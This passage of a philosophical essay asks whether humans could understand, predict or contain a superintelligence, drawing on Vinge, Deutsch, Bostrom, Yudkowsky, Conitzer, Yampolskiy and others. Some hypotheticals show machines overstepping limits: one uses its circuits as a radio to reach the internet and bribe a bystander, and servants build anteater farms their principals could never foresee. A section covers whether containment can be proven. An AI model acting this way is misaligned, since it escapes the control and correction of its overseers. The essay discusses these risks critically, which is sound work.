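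Sullivan's argument also applies to too many things. Stephen Wolfram points out in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* that the threshold for universal computation is low. Mathematicians have designed universal machines with only about two dozen rules. A well-trained pigeon might learn to peck according to those rules, and with a long enough tape it could then carry out any computation. If carrying out a computation were enough for understanding, the pigeon could understand quantum mechanics. So being universal in Turing's sense can't alone explain why we are better than pigeons at understanding things.

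People can also understand things that they can't calculate. The Ackermann function has a short definition, but its value for the inputs 4 and 2 has 19,729 digits, and its value for 5 and 5 has too many digits to write down anywhere in the universe. A student can still understand why the function grows so quickly. The LessWrong commenter who raised this example thought that someone with an infinite notebook and unlimited time could work out the value for 5 and 5 by hand and still have no sense of what the result meant.

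Sullivan's defenders might say that the child and the paper together understand the calculation, even if the child alone does not. But if somebody emulated a superintelligence on paper, anything there that understood its thoughts would be the superintelligence, and the person with the pencil might be as puzzled as before.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch claims that people are universal explainers, meaning that they can explain anything that can be explained. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes his answer to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's.

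Deutsch replied that Rees could mean one of two things. If our brains lack speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If we lack something that no computer could supply, then saying we can't understand part of the world is "just another claim that the world is not explicable". Deutsch thought this was an appeal to the supernatural, and that anyone who accepted it might as well have kept the Greek myth that explained winter by Persephone's yearly stay in the underworld.

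The second half of this argument doesn't work, because something that people can't explain may still have an explanation. Nagel's nine-year-olds can't understand Maxwell's equations, but electricity isn't supernatural. If one of them used Deutsch's argument, he would wrongly conclude that his species could explain everything. Deutsch's argument is more convincing as practical advice, since people who decide that a question is beyond them tend to stop working on it. Hanson complained that Vinge's word "unknowable" was having this effect on many smart people.

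Deutsch also considered whether other minds might have special hardware for ideas that we can't grasp. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*, that such hardware could only be a kind of computer, so an artificial device could send the same signals to the rest of a person's brain and supply the missing ability. He guessed that changing an ape's brain neuron by neuron could even give it a fully human intellect, though he thought doing so would be highly immoral.

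He may be right, but this makes the universality claim much less interesting. Vinge had already allowed that his dog might gain human insight if someone "cleverly rewired" its mind. A person might likewise understand a superintelligence if given its abilities. The claim helps people who want to stay as they are only if human minds are already general enough. One of the LessWrong commenters thought that a gradually enhanced future self might come to understand anything but couldn't explain it to the present self.

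Patel asked whether the claim was true even of people alive today. He said that between 21 and 24 per cent of Americans score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people have trouble totalling a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, unless they had brain damage, but that they would first have to learn a lot about the culture that quantum computing belongs to. He mentioned relatives who had been forced to emigrate and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. Patel objected that identical twins have similar IQ scores even when they grow up in different families. Deutsch replied that such studies can't control for everything that might affect a child.

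Deutsch may well be right that many more people could learn quantum computing. But people invented quantum computing, so this wouldn't show whether people could learn something no human could have thought of.

### Miles's ceiling

James Miles appears to go even further than Deutsch. In his 2024 *Philosophy Now* essay *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, he argues that evolution can't produce minds more intelligent than ours anywhere in the universe. He starts from the biologist John Maynard Smith's list of eight major transitions in the history of life, which ends with high intelligence through language. Before that transition, Miles argues, animals that depend on cooperation couldn't become very clever, because clever animals cheat one another and can live together only in small groups. Language and a complex brain allowed our ancestors to form enormous groups held together by shared ideas.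 From then on, he thinks, natural selection had no way to make them cleverer. Aliens would get stuck at the same point, with an average IQ of around 100, however good their technology.

If Miles is right, Rees needn't worry about aliens that evolved to be much cleverer than us. But it wouldn't follow that we can understand everything. Miles thinks evolution stopped raising our intelligence once culture held our groups together, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if that were also the point at which minds became able to understand everything. His limit also doesn't apply to machines that people design. His worry about those is instead that an AI modelled on biology might have no compassion.

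Culture also probably doesn't protect people from natural selection. For instance, some human populations evolved the ability to digest milk as adults after their ancestors began keeping dairy animals. Similarly, people who learn well from their culture might have more surviving children than people who don't.

### How much paper helps

If human reasoning is general but limited in memory and speed, we need to know how far aids can make up for those limits. Wolfram says that an adult can hold perhaps five or seven "chunks", or items, in working memory while thinking, and that this limits how many phrases we can nest inside one another before we lose track. "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased caught died" is grammatical, but most people have to stop and work it out. A reader with a pencil can write down that the dog chased the cat, the cat caught the mouse and the mouse died, and the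 whole story is then easy to remember.

Learning a concept helps in a similar way. For a doctor, "immunity" is a single item that stands for years of study, so she can think about it along with several other things. A small working memory therefore needn't keep anyone from understanding complicated subjects. It is a more serious limit when an idea has many parts that all affect one another and that nobody can group into larger units. Seven parts form 21 pairs, but a hundred form 4,950, and someone could examine every pair in a notebook and still not see how the whole thing works.

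Wolfram gives some reason to think that such ideas exist. He argues that the world is full of processes whose outcome we can learn only by running them step by step, but that these processes always have some features that allow a shortcut. Brains look for those shortcuts, and people name the ones they care about. He estimates that a human language has about 30,000 common words, and suggests that a bigger brain might be able to use millions. Some of its concepts might have too many connected parts for us to hold in mind at once. But he is speculating, and he thinks our current knowledge of computation puts us in a better position to discuss such minds than a cat is in to understand algebra.

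Deutsch liked to quote Einstein's remark "My pencil and I are more clever than I". A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* answered that the pencil helped because Einstein could take the important points back into his head and reason further with them. This suggests that we can tell whether paper or software has helped someone understand an idea by checking whether she has a summary she can use without them, for example to predict a new case or notice a mistake. By this test, if the idea has no such summary, these tools can't help her understand it.

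Speed is also a problem. A laptop performs billions of simple operations every second, and a clerk who did one per second without sleeping would need about 32 years to do a billion. Aaronson imagines a mind that runs ten thousand times faster than ours, and we would need 27 years to follow one day of its thought. A computer could do the steps for us, but we wouldn't necessarily understand the result. Even an explanation in plain English might be too long to read, since someone who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for sixty years would get through only about 2.6 billion words.

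A community can read more than that. Hanson argued that individuals can handle only so much complexity, but humanity as a whole has no such limit. Mathematicians did something like this with the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. About a hundred of them worked on the proof, which takes up more than ten thousand pages, and hardly anyone has read it all. Here too, people who haven't read the work can use it because it has a good summary, a short list of 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions.

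Sullivan noted in the discussion among Finney and colleagues that chief executives already base their decisions on far more information processing than any human mind could do. The head of an aircraft company can ask about any bolt in an aeroplane but not every one, so she usually has to trust her staff. A large organisation that studied a superintelligence would be in much the same position.

### Closed in principle or out of reach in practice

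Vinge conceded that he had no decisive argument against Hanson, whose view had seemed more and more plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. He said that some of the reasons for his contrary intuition depended on guesses about superhuman minds, especially comparisons with computer networks. He also told Sullivan that he didn't expect superhuman minds to work out why anything exists or to compute effectively with infinite numbers.

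Later in the discussion among Finney and colleagues, Vinge wrote that the "innate flexibility of the human mind" could cope with past technological changes, but that the next would very likely be a greater kind of change. He added that people who had enhanced their own minds might adapt to it easily.

This view is compatible with the universality claim. An idea that isn't closed in principle, in McGinn's sense, can still be out of reach in practice, perhaps because people would die before they finished the explanation. Sullivan thought people could eventually understand a superintelligence in detail, but he warned that this understanding "might be obsolete when it came". He compared it to an old computer trying to crack codes that a much newer one changes every day.

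Most predictions about the future require only a practical limit on understanding. Suppose a machine recommends an economic policy, the government has to decide by the end of the year, and a full explanation would take thirty years to follow. The ministers will have to decide without understanding the reasons, even though people could understand them given enough time. The prediction that people will never understand such machines, however much time and help they have, requires that such understanding be closed to the human mind in principle. Vinge gave no good argument for such closure, and Hanson, Sullivan and Deutsch didn't rule it out.

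To predict whether people will keep up with machines in practice, we would need to know how fast machines come up with new ideas, how briefly those ideas can be explained, and whether anyone will explain them. A student who learns one page a day from a teacher who writes two will fall further behind every day, even if she could understand every page.

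## Whether a more capable mind's ethics would make sense to us

A government that can't follow a machine's reasoning in time might still take its advice if it knew the machine's goals and the reasons for them. But Vinge thought that the values of superhuman minds would be strange, because those minds would not be separate from one another as ours are.

### Minds that copy and merge

Vinge argued that our ideas of good and evil assume "isolated, immutable minds" connected by slow links. People exchange a few dozen bits of information a second when they talk, whereas Vinge guessed that a connection into the optic nerve might carry a million. He thought superhuman minds would copy and merge parts of themselves, and would grow or shrink to suit the problem.

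Copying and merging minds would cause trouble for promises and punishment. Suppose Anna promises to look after Ben's garden and then makes an exact copy of herself. Both Annas remember promising, and it isn't obvious whether both owe Ben the work. If one Anna robs a shop and then merges with the other, a judge can't punish the thief without also punishing someone who remembers staying at home.

Vinge had only a rough idea of what might replace the old ethical frame. He suggested there could be rules that distinguish self from others by the bandwidth of the connection between them. Two minds that exchanged thoughts as fast as the two halves of a brain would then count as one person, so neither could steal from the other. But bandwidth can rise gradually, so the rule needs a cutoff, and it is hard to see why taking something should be theft just below the cutoff but not just above it.

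People already deal with milder versions of these problems. When two companies merge, the new one usually takes on the debts of both. Courts sometimes have to decide whether to imprison a man of seventy for something he did at twenty, when he may have little in common with his younger self. These cases suggest that we would adapt our ideas of debt and guilt before we gave them up. Vinge also expected some ethical notions to survive, and he saw the new era as part of a tradition of change and cooperation that he thought might have begun before life did.

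Vinge thought that a mind that lived for thousands of years without growing would come to resemble a repeating tape loop. But if it grew enough and then looked back, he asked, what fellow-feeling could it have with the mind it started as? That is a good reason to wonder whether a superintelligence would care about us, but not to think that we couldn't understand its ethics, since we know how people lose sympathy for those they have left behind.

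### Whether only people have morality

According to the argument from animals, a break in our history left other animals unable to grasp our ethics. The primatologist Frans de Waal (2005) doubted that morality began with such a break. In a lecture he later expanded in the book *Primates and Philosophers*, he attacked what he called veneer theory, the view that morality is a thin, recent layer over a selfish animal nature. In a review of the book, Pigliucci (2007) describes its two aims as showing that people are moral by nature and sketching how morality could have evolved from simpler building blocks in our ancestors.

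De Waal argued that if morality were a recent addition, it should depend on the newest parts of the brain and produce behaviour unlike anything in other animals. But neuroscientists had found that moral dilemmas activate emotional centres much older than our species. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because recent abilities can also rely on old parts of the brain. Reading uses areas that evolved for seeing, but nobody could read until a few thousand years ago.

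The evidence from behaviour is more direct. De Waal cited experiments from the 1960s in which rhesus monkeys could get food by pulling a chain that also gave another monkey an electric shock. After seeing the effect on the other monkey, one stopped pulling for five days and another for twelve. Strether (2012), in *Frans de Waal*, quotes him describing his own best-known experiment, in which pairs of capuchin monkeys did a simple task for food. They would do it many times in a row if both got cucumber, but if one got a grape, which capuchins much prefer, the other soon refused to work or to eat its cucumber.

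The rhesus monkeys' behaviour looks like sympathy, though they may simply have found the other monkey's distress unpleasant. The capuchins may have resented the unfairness, or just been disappointed not to get a grape they could see. Even if they did resent it, the monkey that complained was the one given cucumber, the worse reward, whereas a person with a sense of justice can also object to an unfair arrangement that favours her.

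The philosopher Christine Korsgaard (2010), in *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality*, argued that such experiments leave out an essential feature of morality, normative self-government, which is the capacity to do something because you think you ought to. She accepted that scientists had found many supposedly human traits in other animals. Her claim was about the form of moral motivation, not its content, so an animal could be kind without this capacity. A monkey that stops pulling the chain acts on a feeling, while a person with the same feeling can also ask whether it is a good reason to go hungry, and can act on the answer.

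Korsgaard, one of four philosophers who replied to de Waal in *Primates and Philosophers*, disagreed with him less than it seems. De Waal granted there that only people worry about why they think what they think and try to make their moral views consistent. They disagreed mostly about how much of morality involves this kind of reflection. De Waal was probably right about how people behave most of the time, since few of us consult a principle before comforting a crying child. But the part of morality Korsgaard described produces law and moral argument, which are what other animals can't grasp, according to the argument from animals.

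If she was right, the break in ethics between other animals and humans gives little support to the idea of a second break between humans and a more capable mind. A capuchin can't ask whether its own anger is justified, so it can't ask whether a person's anger is either. We can ask whether any motive described to us is justified, including a machine's, though we might not be able to follow the answer.

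### New wrongs

Some of a superintelligence's ethics might puzzle us only because we have never encountered the things they concern. Insider trading is an example from our own history. A director learns that her company is about to lose its largest customer, and the day before the announcement she sells her shares to somebody who doesn't know. An Ice Age hunter could not have committed this wrong or had an opinion about it.

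Someone could explain insider trading to a hunter who has never heard of a company. He would have to learn what a company is, why people buy parts of one and how the price depends on what they expect. After that, the wrong would be familiar to him, because a company director has used something she knew to cheat a person who relied on her. Jury tampering is similar. It makes no sense to people who have no juries, but they may well know what it is to bribe a witness.

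Some economists have argued that insider trading does little harm, because it moves prices closer to what shares are worth. People who want to ban it can still see why that counts as a reason.

Vinge's merging minds are probably another example. If they had rules about when one copy may speak for another, we would have to learn a lot about how copies live to understand those rules, and that might take longer than anyone has. This would be the practical limit described in the previous section, and it would restrict our understanding of their ethics no more than our understanding of their engineering.

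### Values that are strange but easy to state

A superintelligence could also care about something that we would never care about. In the 1998 debate that Hanson organised, the philosopher Nick Bostrom saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, except that it was hard to imagine why anybody would build one. He was arguing against the idea that any sufficiently intelligent being will eventually revolt and take up a worthier goal. He thought this might be a law of human psychology, though he doubted it, and that a superintelligence need not have a human psychology.

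A child could say that this machine wants benches, and knowing this would help us predict what it does. We may still lack evaluative access to that aim, because we might not see why benches give the machine a reason to do anything. But people can't fully explain their own wants either. A man who takes an aspirin for his headache can't say much about why he would rather not be in pain. We accept his answer because we also want to avoid pain. If the machine wants benches for their own sake, there is no further reason to find, and a cleverer observer would understand its aim no better than we do.

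Other strange values do have reasons behind them that we can understand. In *Deep atheism and AI risk*, Carlsmith discusses a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, about insect-like aliens who eat their own children, although the children can suffer. The aliens have thought about this, approve of it and keep doing it even though they no longer have to. Their ancestors had far more young than they could feed, so a parent who spared its own was cheating the rest of the group. The practice is horrible, but a reader can see how it grew out of ideas of fairness and sacrifice much like ours.

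Bostrom later wrote that an AI could be far less human in its motives than a space alien, which would at least have evolved. He also quoted Yudkowsky on the covers of old science-fiction magazines, where giant insects carry off women in torn dresses. The artists seem to have assumed that anyone, even a giant insect, would find the women attractive. We could misread a machine in this way even if its values were simple, but someone could correct our mistake by telling us what the machine wanted.

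### Reasons we might never see

A superintelligence might have good reasons that nobody could ever explain to us. Yudkowsky believed something close to this in 1998. In his contribution to the same debate, he wrote that if superintelligences exterminated you, their reasons would be so compelling that you would help them if somebody raised you to their level.

Such an event would look to its victims exactly like a massacre by a machine that wanted to make benches. This is the main difficulty with finding evidence for reasons we can't understand. Nagel's nine-year-olds could rightly suspect that adults had some reasons they couldn't understand, but a nine-year-old who watches an adult do something baffling can't tell whether the adult is wise, mistaken or mad.

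In *Could Anything Be Right?* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that a morality entirely outside our reach would not be a morality. He imagined a rightness that no human could perceive or want to perceive, and that no argument could make appealing to anyone. He asked what would make this a morality and not just a stone tablet with "Thou shalt murder" written on it. He borrowed Davidson's example of someone who thinks that beavers are pure white, live in deserts and weigh 300 pounds. Such a person has no beliefs about beavers, true or false. Similarly, someone who knew nothing about right and wrong wouldn't be talking about morality when he used those words.

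One reader replied that our moral intuitions might be as arbitrary as the tablet, since we got them from our genes and didn't choose them. Another weakness is that Yudkowsky's argument rules out only a morality wholly beyond us. The nine-year-olds know that cruelty is wrong, so they are talking about morality when they say so. But they may never understand why a judge should free a man she believes is guilty because the police broke the rules. We too could know a good deal about morality and be unable to understand the rest.

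Suppose a machine had often raised moral considerations that nobody had thought of, and people had come to accept them after long discussion. We would then have some reason to take its moral judgements seriously even when we couldn't follow them. That reason would be stronger if separately built machines reached the same judgement without communicating, though machines that had learned from the same books might share the same mistake. It would also be stronger if the cleverest people, or people who had enhanced their minds, could follow the first part of the argument and found it sound.

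The machine's willingness to change its aims would also matter. A machine that wants only benches will change its plans when it learns something new, but it won't reconsider whether benches are worth making. If a machine sometimes gave up an aim because of an argument, and other machines could predict which arguments would persuade it, it would look more like a mind that responds to reasons.

All of this would suggest only that there was something to understand. To conclude that people could never understand it, we would also need to see good teachers try for a long time and fail. Even then, somebody might later find a better explanation.

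### What ants could ask of people

If a superintelligence has options we could never think of, it may be hard to tell it what we want, even if it is perfectly obedient. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer points out that nobody can give an example of such an option. So he imagines that ants have got humans to serve them, and tells the story through the memoirs of seven of the servants. He assumes that the humans do what the ants ask, as the ants understand the request.

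Suppose ants could ask people for help with the jobs ants know about. People would build bridges for the colonies and spear anteaters, with little thought for their own safety. If the ants then started dying in large numbers from an infectious disease, nobody could help, because building bridges and hunting never required anyone to learn about such diseases.

The ants might do better to leave the methods to the humans and make them feel deep satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater near a colony. The humans then cover much of the land with anteater farms and release the animals beside the colonies for the pleasure of killing them. Some of the anteaters eat many ants first. People who worry about AI often describe similar failures, such as a machine that turns everything into paperclips, but we can foresee those. The ants couldn't have foreseen an anteater farm, and nobody could explain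 one to them afterwards.

The ants could guard against this by restricting what people do. If people may study in their spare time but must otherwise keep to their usual task of building bridges, they can identify the fungus that is killing the ants but can't treat it, and the colonies collapse. If people may only give the ants information, they can tell them where food and predators are but can't explain the fungus. If people may take only actions that ants recognise, they can steer infected ants away from the colony but can't use an antifungal drug, and many colonies still die.

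The ants could instead declare the anthill sacred and let people do anything else to protect it. People then build laboratories across Mars and other planets to keep the ants safe, though the ants don't know what a planet is. The ants survive but can never leave Earth, because that would mean changing the anthill. Conitzer suggests they might have liked to live on other planets, even in slightly different anthills.

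Finally, the ants could ask people to do what ants would want if they understood everything that people understand. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that time would pass more slowly for them and they could watch other colonies develop. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because an ant that understood relativity would be so different from any actual ant. If the Council gave up and instead tried to give the ants as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, it would be acting on its own idea of what is good for them.

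Narrow instructions stop the humans from giving the help that matters most, while broad ones leave the ants with no control over what happens. Conitzer's stories make this trade-off vivid, but much of their force comes from the choice of ants. Ants can't understand an explanation of disease, and as Finney said of insects in general, they probably don't understand anything. If the Ice Age hunter had modern servants, they could tell him about the anteater farm before building it, and he could say no. They could also teach him about infection and ask whether he wanted the drug. He would still be recognisably the same man after learning this, so the question of what he would want if he understood usually has an answer.

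Conitzer finds it fairly plausible that language and culture will keep extending what people can understand, but he doesn't see how anyone could be confident that nothing important will remain beyond their understanding. As evidence for such limits, he mentions that physicists still lack an intuitive feel for quantum mechanics. This is poor evidence, because a hunter who knew that a drug worked and what it would do to his children could decide whether to use it without any feel for the chemistry.

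He also allows that some outcomes may be acceptable. People might settle for a machine that only answers questions and give up the other help it could have given. He thinks many researchers who work on such methods have a less extreme AI in mind, perhaps one that is far better than people at some things but not at others. The story of the sacred anthill is worrying even for them, because the arrangement it describes would go wrong even if the servants were no cleverer than their masters. People who forbid any change to their way of life may regret it once they learn what else was possible.

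### Leaving ethics to the machine

The ants might have avoided all this by asking people to do whatever was right. Conitzer notes that this approach is more attractive if moral realism is true, meaning there are facts about right and wrong. A superintelligence would be more likely than we are to discover those facts, and might then act on them. But he also asks what we would do if it turned out to be right to let humanity die out gradually and fill the universe with a society of lizards.

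In a message to the Extropians list in December 1998, Yudkowsky argued that people should leave moral obligations to the superintelligences and stop trying to impose their own guesses. Bostrom had objected that people already know some moral truths, such as that it is wrong to torture innocent people for a little fun. Yudkowsky replied that there was at least a 90 per cent probability that such torture was not right, and that he would cheerfully shoot the torturer, but that he couldn't be sure it was wrong.

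Yudkowsky had conflated recognising what is good with being moved to do it. Bostrom then separated the two, arguing that a sufficiently intelligent being should be capable of the first but might lack the second, just as some very intelligent people are very wicked. He therefore wanted to build strong moral drives into superintelligences. Yudkowsky (1998) replied that people would get those drives wrong. If a machine had to keep humans alive and its makers had defined "human" too rigidly, it might force people to live for ever and forbid them to change themselves, even to relieve their boredom. Bostrom's distinction doesn't solve this problem, which is much the same as that of the sacred anthill.

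Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* reconstructed the argument he had believed since 1997. If life has no meaning, no choice is better than any other, so we can ignore that case when we decide what to do. If life has a meaning, people have failed to find it in 2,500 years of philosophy, so the answer probably lies "outside human concept-space" and we need a superintelligence to find it. Either way, nobody could have a good reason not to build one.

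The inference about concepts is weak. Philosophers might have failed because the question was confused, and Yudkowsky later came to think that the problem was his own confusion. But his most important premise was one he hadn't noticed, that "should" was a force that would bind any mind that worked out what it should do. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he described the flaw as treating a "universally compelling argument" and "right" as the same thing without justification.

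Yudkowsky could have kept his other premises. There may be facts about right and wrong, and a superintelligence may be the best at finding them. But without the premise he dropped, it could find them all and go on making benches. He later gave the economist Bryan Caplan a list of the claims behind his fears about AI, which included "moral internalism is false". Moral internalism is the view that nobody can sincerely judge that she ought to do something without being at least a little motivated to do it. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, but found the other claims too full of jargon to be sure whether he agreed with them.

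Yudkowsky's doubts began in 2000 with what seemed a small problem. It occurred to him that some people, presumably including his funder Brian Atkins, might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. To deal with this unlikely case, he tried to work out how a programmer could write a morality into a machine, and found that he could no longer rely on a mysterious rightness to fill the gaps in his account.

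He described the final step in *My Naturalistic Awakening*. He had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, and while writing a science-fiction story he invented a third process. All three steer the future into a narrow range of outcomes. He realized that a machine could do this very well for any outcome, depending on its goal. The machine he had wanted to build would have wiped out humanity for no purpose and turned everything it could reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

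Some people still defend the premise he gave up. Its opponents usually hold the orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* replies with the example of a man who enjoys pleasure and dislikes pain but doesn't care what happens to him on certain days of the week. It argues that if he were fully rational, he would see that the day makes no difference to how bad a pain is. By the same reasoning, a vastly intelligent machine would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and would change its goal.

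Dung's *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* discusses a similar argument by the philosophers Müller and Cannon. They point out that people can step back from their goals and ask whether they are reasonable, and argue that a superintelligence should be able to do so too. This ability is close to what Korsgaard called normative self-government. But she considered it a special capacity that kind and clever animals lack, so a machine might be brilliant and lack it too. The man who ignores pain on some days is also an easier case than the machine because he already cares about pain on all the others, whereas it is not clear what a machine that had never cared about pleasure would be overlooking.

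Yudkowsky didn't give up deference completely. In 2008, one of his readers understood his new plan to be an AI that would do what much wiser versions of ourselves would want. That resembles the task of the ants' Council, though the question is more likely to have an answer for people. In 1998 he had wanted people to rely on something much less secure. He admitted then that it would be a real problem if superintelligences were not bound by morality, and that he saw no way of finding out "short of trying it".

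## What can be predicted and checked without understanding

In 1998 Yudkowsky thought the only way to learn how a superintelligence would behave was to build one. Ten years later he thought people could know something about its behavior in advance, even if they couldn't follow its reasoning. His *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) describes a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict which way the friend will turn at each junction, but he is confident that they will arrive. He needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight and can find the way, but he doesn't need to know the streets.

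### Vingean uncertainty

As a young writer, Vinge tried something close to a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell turned it down with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The entry *Vingean uncertainty* on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI safety, is named after him. Vingean uncertainty is the state of someone who faces a more intelligent agent and becomes less sure what it will do but more sure of the outcome.

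The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If its programmers could have predicted every move, they could have played as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. They couldn't, but they knew that it would try to win.

Arbital compares Deep Blue with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Suppose you assign a probability to each legal move before each of Deep Blue's turns, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but you should expect a much easier game against RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought was poor, the move is probably better than you realized. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it is probably just an unlucky draw. Your probabilities leave out the fact that Deep Blue chooses its moves because they lead to a win.

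Chess players put numbers on such forecasts with the Elo rating system, which the physicist Arpad Elo designed. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. For a player rated d points below the opponent,

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(d/400))

A player 400 points behind should score 1/11, or about 9 per cent. For a gap of 700 points, the expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(700/400)), or about 1.7 per cent. Over a hundred games, the weaker player might draw three and lose the rest. *Some comments on the Rating system*, from the international chess federation (FIDE), describes the formula as a close approximation to the official tables. But FIDE's *Table of changes R&B Rating Regulations* (2024) shows that in rapid and blitz chess the federation counts any gap above 400 points as 400, so the figure for 700 is an extrapolation.

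The formula relies on the players' past results and on everybody knowing what counts as a win, and it contains nothing about openings or tactics. A new superintelligence would have no such record outside a few tests, and people might be wrong about what it was trying to do. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It, extends the chess example to AIs that act in the world. It argues that the smarter they are, the harder it is to predict their actions and the easier it is to predict that they will achieve their goals. That is plausible, but it only helps people who know what those goals are.

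How a goal is reached matters too. In chess only the result counts, but a friend who drove on the pavement to get you to the airport would have done a lot of harm on the way. Conitzer's ants could have correctly predicted that the humans would kill anteaters, but they couldn't have predicted the anteater farms.

A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that there is nothing strange about predicting an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. If he sets a thermostat to 20°C, he can predict the temperature of the room, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. This kind of prediction requires only something that adjusts its actions to reach a goal, and some evidence that it does this well, so he is right that no superior mind is needed.

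We might also work out some of an agent's methods without knowing its goal. In an example from Arbital, people find a huge alien machine full of superconducting cables. They could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently, even if they had no idea what the electricity was for.

### Why the domain matters

An agent is cognitively uncontainable when people can't hold all of its possible strategies in their minds. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) explains that this depends on the domain. A novice can't imagine everything the best chess program might do on the board, but knows it won't knock the board over. In tic-tac-toe, even a superintelligence could do no better than draw against a person who knows the basic strategy.

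*rich domain* calls a domain rich if it has too many irregular possibilities for us to search and we can't easily rule things out. It ranks tic-tac-toe on paper as the least rich of its examples, but ranks real-world tic-tac-toe above chess and Go on paper. Yudkowsky imagines a machine in the real-world game that uses its own circuits as a radio transmitter, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent.

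Unpredictable behaviour is poor evidence that a machine is more capable than we are. Yudkowsky points out that a program might search options that people find hard to explore and still be less competent than a person overall.

He reserves "strong" uncontainability for strategies that we wouldn't recognise as good even if we saw them. Somebody from the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house might think of bringing in water from a river. If a visitor from our time showed him a drawing of an air conditioner, he would have no reason to think it would work. *Strong uncontainability* uses nearly the same example and points out that he lacks knowledge rather than cleverness, since he doesn't know how pressure affects temperature or how electricity can drive a motor.

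The example is therefore about missing knowledge, like Boudry's story of the aliens who visited Ice Age humans. Someone could teach the medieval householder how the air conditioner works. Even without lessons, he could check the result by switching it on and feeling the cold air. The example doesn't help to answer whether a superintelligence would have methods that nobody could explain to us even afterwards.

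### Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Roman Yampolskiy (2019), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, tried to prove that nobody can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. He argued that anyone who could predict them could also make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. This would contradict the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

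Yampolskiy's argument that a less intelligent agent cannot predict a smarter one's decisions applies only to predicting all of them. When the best chess program in the world is in check and has one legal move, a beginner knows what it will play. A stronger player might predict 39 of the program's 40 moves in a game and still be much worse than the program, because his choice for the other move would have lost his queen. Yampolskiy claims only that specific actions cannot be predicted "precisely and consistently", and he accepts that statistical forecasts could do better than chance.

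The proof also assumes that people predict unaided. If a chess program has no random element, anyone with a second copy can run it from the same position and learn what the first will play, even without knowing the rules. Yampolskiy could reply that the person and her computer are together as smart as the program, but then his result would apply only to people without computers. Predicting this way would be harder for a machine that acts in the world, since the copy would need to receive the same information and finish first.

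Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability means AI can never be completely safe, though people can still make it safer. The proof alone doesn't establish this, because safety might depend on limits that hold whatever the machine decides, and such limits can be easy to predict. For example, people who couldn't predict Deep Blue's next move still knew it would be legal.

Another impossibility argument comes from the theory of computation. Alfonseca and colleagues argued that nobody can guarantee the safety of a superintelligence, because no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it will ever do something unsafe. Someone with such a procedure could take any harmless program, add an unsafe action at the end, and check whether the combination was safe. The combination would be unsafe only if the original program stopped running and the added action was reached, so the check would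 also show whether the original program ever stops. Turing proved that no procedure can decide this for all programs.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on risks to humanity, argues that engineers don't need to judge every possible program. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Likewise, no method can settle every mathematical statement, but we can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. CSER adds that engineers can write programs that are easier to check. This answers the argument from computation, but it doesn't show that anyone could write a superintelligence that way.

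### Goals, economics and physics

Two contributors to Hanson's 1998 debate tried to say what people could predict about a world with superintelligences. Bostrom expected that a superintelligence would spread through space in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light. He thought that if several superintelligences competed, people could use economics to predict some of their behaviour, as they do with companies.

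Bostrom also suggested predicting a superintelligence's behavior from its goals. People will build the first superintelligence and can influence what it values. A forecaster could therefore list the values that the most influential people are likely to have at the time, and expect the machine to arrange matter to suit one of them. Bostrom allowed that a serious mistake could give the machine some other goal, such as wanting only park benches, and the forecast might then be far off. Even a forecaster who knew the machine's goal might not know what it would build. It isn't obvious, for instance, what a machine that wanted as much pleasure as possible would build.

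The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that prediction doesn't require certainty. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Clinton would beat Dole, but people had good grounds for thinking it very likely. Nielsen suggested starting by ruling things out. According to special relativity, anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send messages into the past, so probably no mind will ever do it. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Their proof used only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s, so we may discover more limits of this kind from what we already know.

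Such limits, like the speed of light, hold for every mind, but they leave a great deal open, including whether a more capable mind would do harm. Nielsen himself wasn't sure how much anyone could say about future social, political and economic institutions.

### Insects and pesticides

Finney's insects get by with much simpler forecasts, covering only the few facts about people that matter to them. He described their instincts as a model of the world in which a person might appear only as a "possible threat".

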